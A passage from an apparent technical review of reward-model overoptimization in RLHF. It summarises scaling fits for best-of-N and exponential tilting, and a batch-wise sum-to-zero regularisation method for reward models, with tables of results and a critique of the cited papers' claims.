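They optimised against each proxy using best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, and exponential tilting, which weights each sampled answer in proportion to exp(score/λ) and so approximates the optimal RLHF policy without training one. For each of ten amounts of data, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N or λ, and then fitted curves to these scores. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve explains.

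| Proxy and labels | √(log M), best-of-N | √(log M), tilting | log M, tilting | √M, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4 billion, exact | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

With exact labels, the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy reached 0.989 with both methods. The results rule out a gain that grows in proportion to √M or M. They are much weaker evidence on whether the gain follows √(log M) or log M, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The difference was not significant for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better.

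In the noisy test, labels followed the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1, so 33.6% of them contradicted the gold model's order. The error rate would be the same if every pair had a score difference of 0.68. The fits were looser than with exact labels, but the gain still grew roughly as the theory predicts. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

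Tilting depends on the distances between scores, which best-of-N ignores, yet both followed the same law. This is consistent with ranking errors being the main limit in this experiment. However, R² measures the shape of the growth, not the size of the gain. Choosing the best λ for each proxy also removes any error in the overall scale of its scores, which would remain if a developer used a fixed λ.

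A developer couldn't reproduce these peaks exactly, because finding the best N or λ required the gold scores. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The fits cover the peak's height, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the advice to let K grow with log M. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

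### Constraining the reward model's scores

Developers can also try to get more reliable scores from the same data. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimization to the internal states from which a reward model computes its scores. In that paper, "overoptimization" means that a reward model improves on familiar data but stalls or gets worse on new prompts or answers, which is closer to what Lambert calls overfitting.

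Hong and colleagues found that the overall size of the last layer's weights hardly changed during training, so the larger score gaps that lower the logistic loss had to come from the internal states. The distance between the states for the chosen and rejected answers grew steadily and became more uneven across pairs. The lengths of the states also varied widely and shifted on new data, and the researchers attribute unreliable scores to this.

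Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

w × (average of all scores in the batch)²

where w is the weight of the penalty. Hong and colleagues say that it pushes hardest on extreme scores, but the formula doesn't support this. The penalty depends only on the batch average, so its gradient is the same for every score in the batch. Scores of 50 and −50 cancel out and incur no penalty.

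BSR directly controls the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. It pulls the overall average score towards zero and, over many random batches, weakly discourages prompts from having different averages. It doesn't directly limit how far a chosen answer's score can exceed a rejected one's. But the lengths of the internal states varied much less in models trained with BSR, so the penalty seems to affect learning in ways the formula alone doesn't explain.

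Hong and colleagues tested the reward models using 51,200 training pairs labelled by ArmoRM, the gold model. The table shows Kendall's τ on new prompts answered by unfamiliar models. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs a reward model ranks as ArmoRM does, minus the share it ranks the other way. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores once that gap reaches a fixed size.

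| Reward model | Standard loss | Hinge loss | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.521 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.631 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.611 |

For the larger Qwen model, BSR raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 79.4% to 80.5%. The gains are small, but BSR matched or beat the standard loss in every test with new prompts or unfamiliar answers. The hinge loss, which limits leads directly, gave mixed results, which suggests that inflated leads are not the whole problem. Dividing the score difference by the size of the two scores made the ranking worse in every case.

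A larger test used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward models and RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts pairs by difficulty. The standard model was a published checkpoint, so other training details may have differed too.

| Penalty weight w | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
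| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

BSR raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones, leaving the overall result unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this worthwhile because RM-Bench reports that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well the trained policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policies with RLOO. With the standard 3-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score stalled in the second half of training, but with BSR it kept rising. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect RLOO, so the improvement must come from changes in the order or spacing of the answers' scores, not from the centring itself.

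With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.6% before RLOO, 8.4% after training with the standard model and 9.0% with BSR. Hong and colleagues describe the 0.6-point difference between the last two as a 7% gain, which is a relative figure, and they give no error bars. BSR had a much larger effect on length, shortening the average answer from 2,180 to 1,337 without lowering the win rate.

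The two reward models' scores also fell in different ranges. During training, the policy's average score stayed between about −11 and −5 under the standard model and between −1 and 1 under BSR. Both runs used λ = 0.05, so if BSR also narrowed the gaps between answers to the same prompt, the KL penalty restrained the BSR policy more strongly. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much of the benefit comes from better ranking and how much from weaker optimisation.
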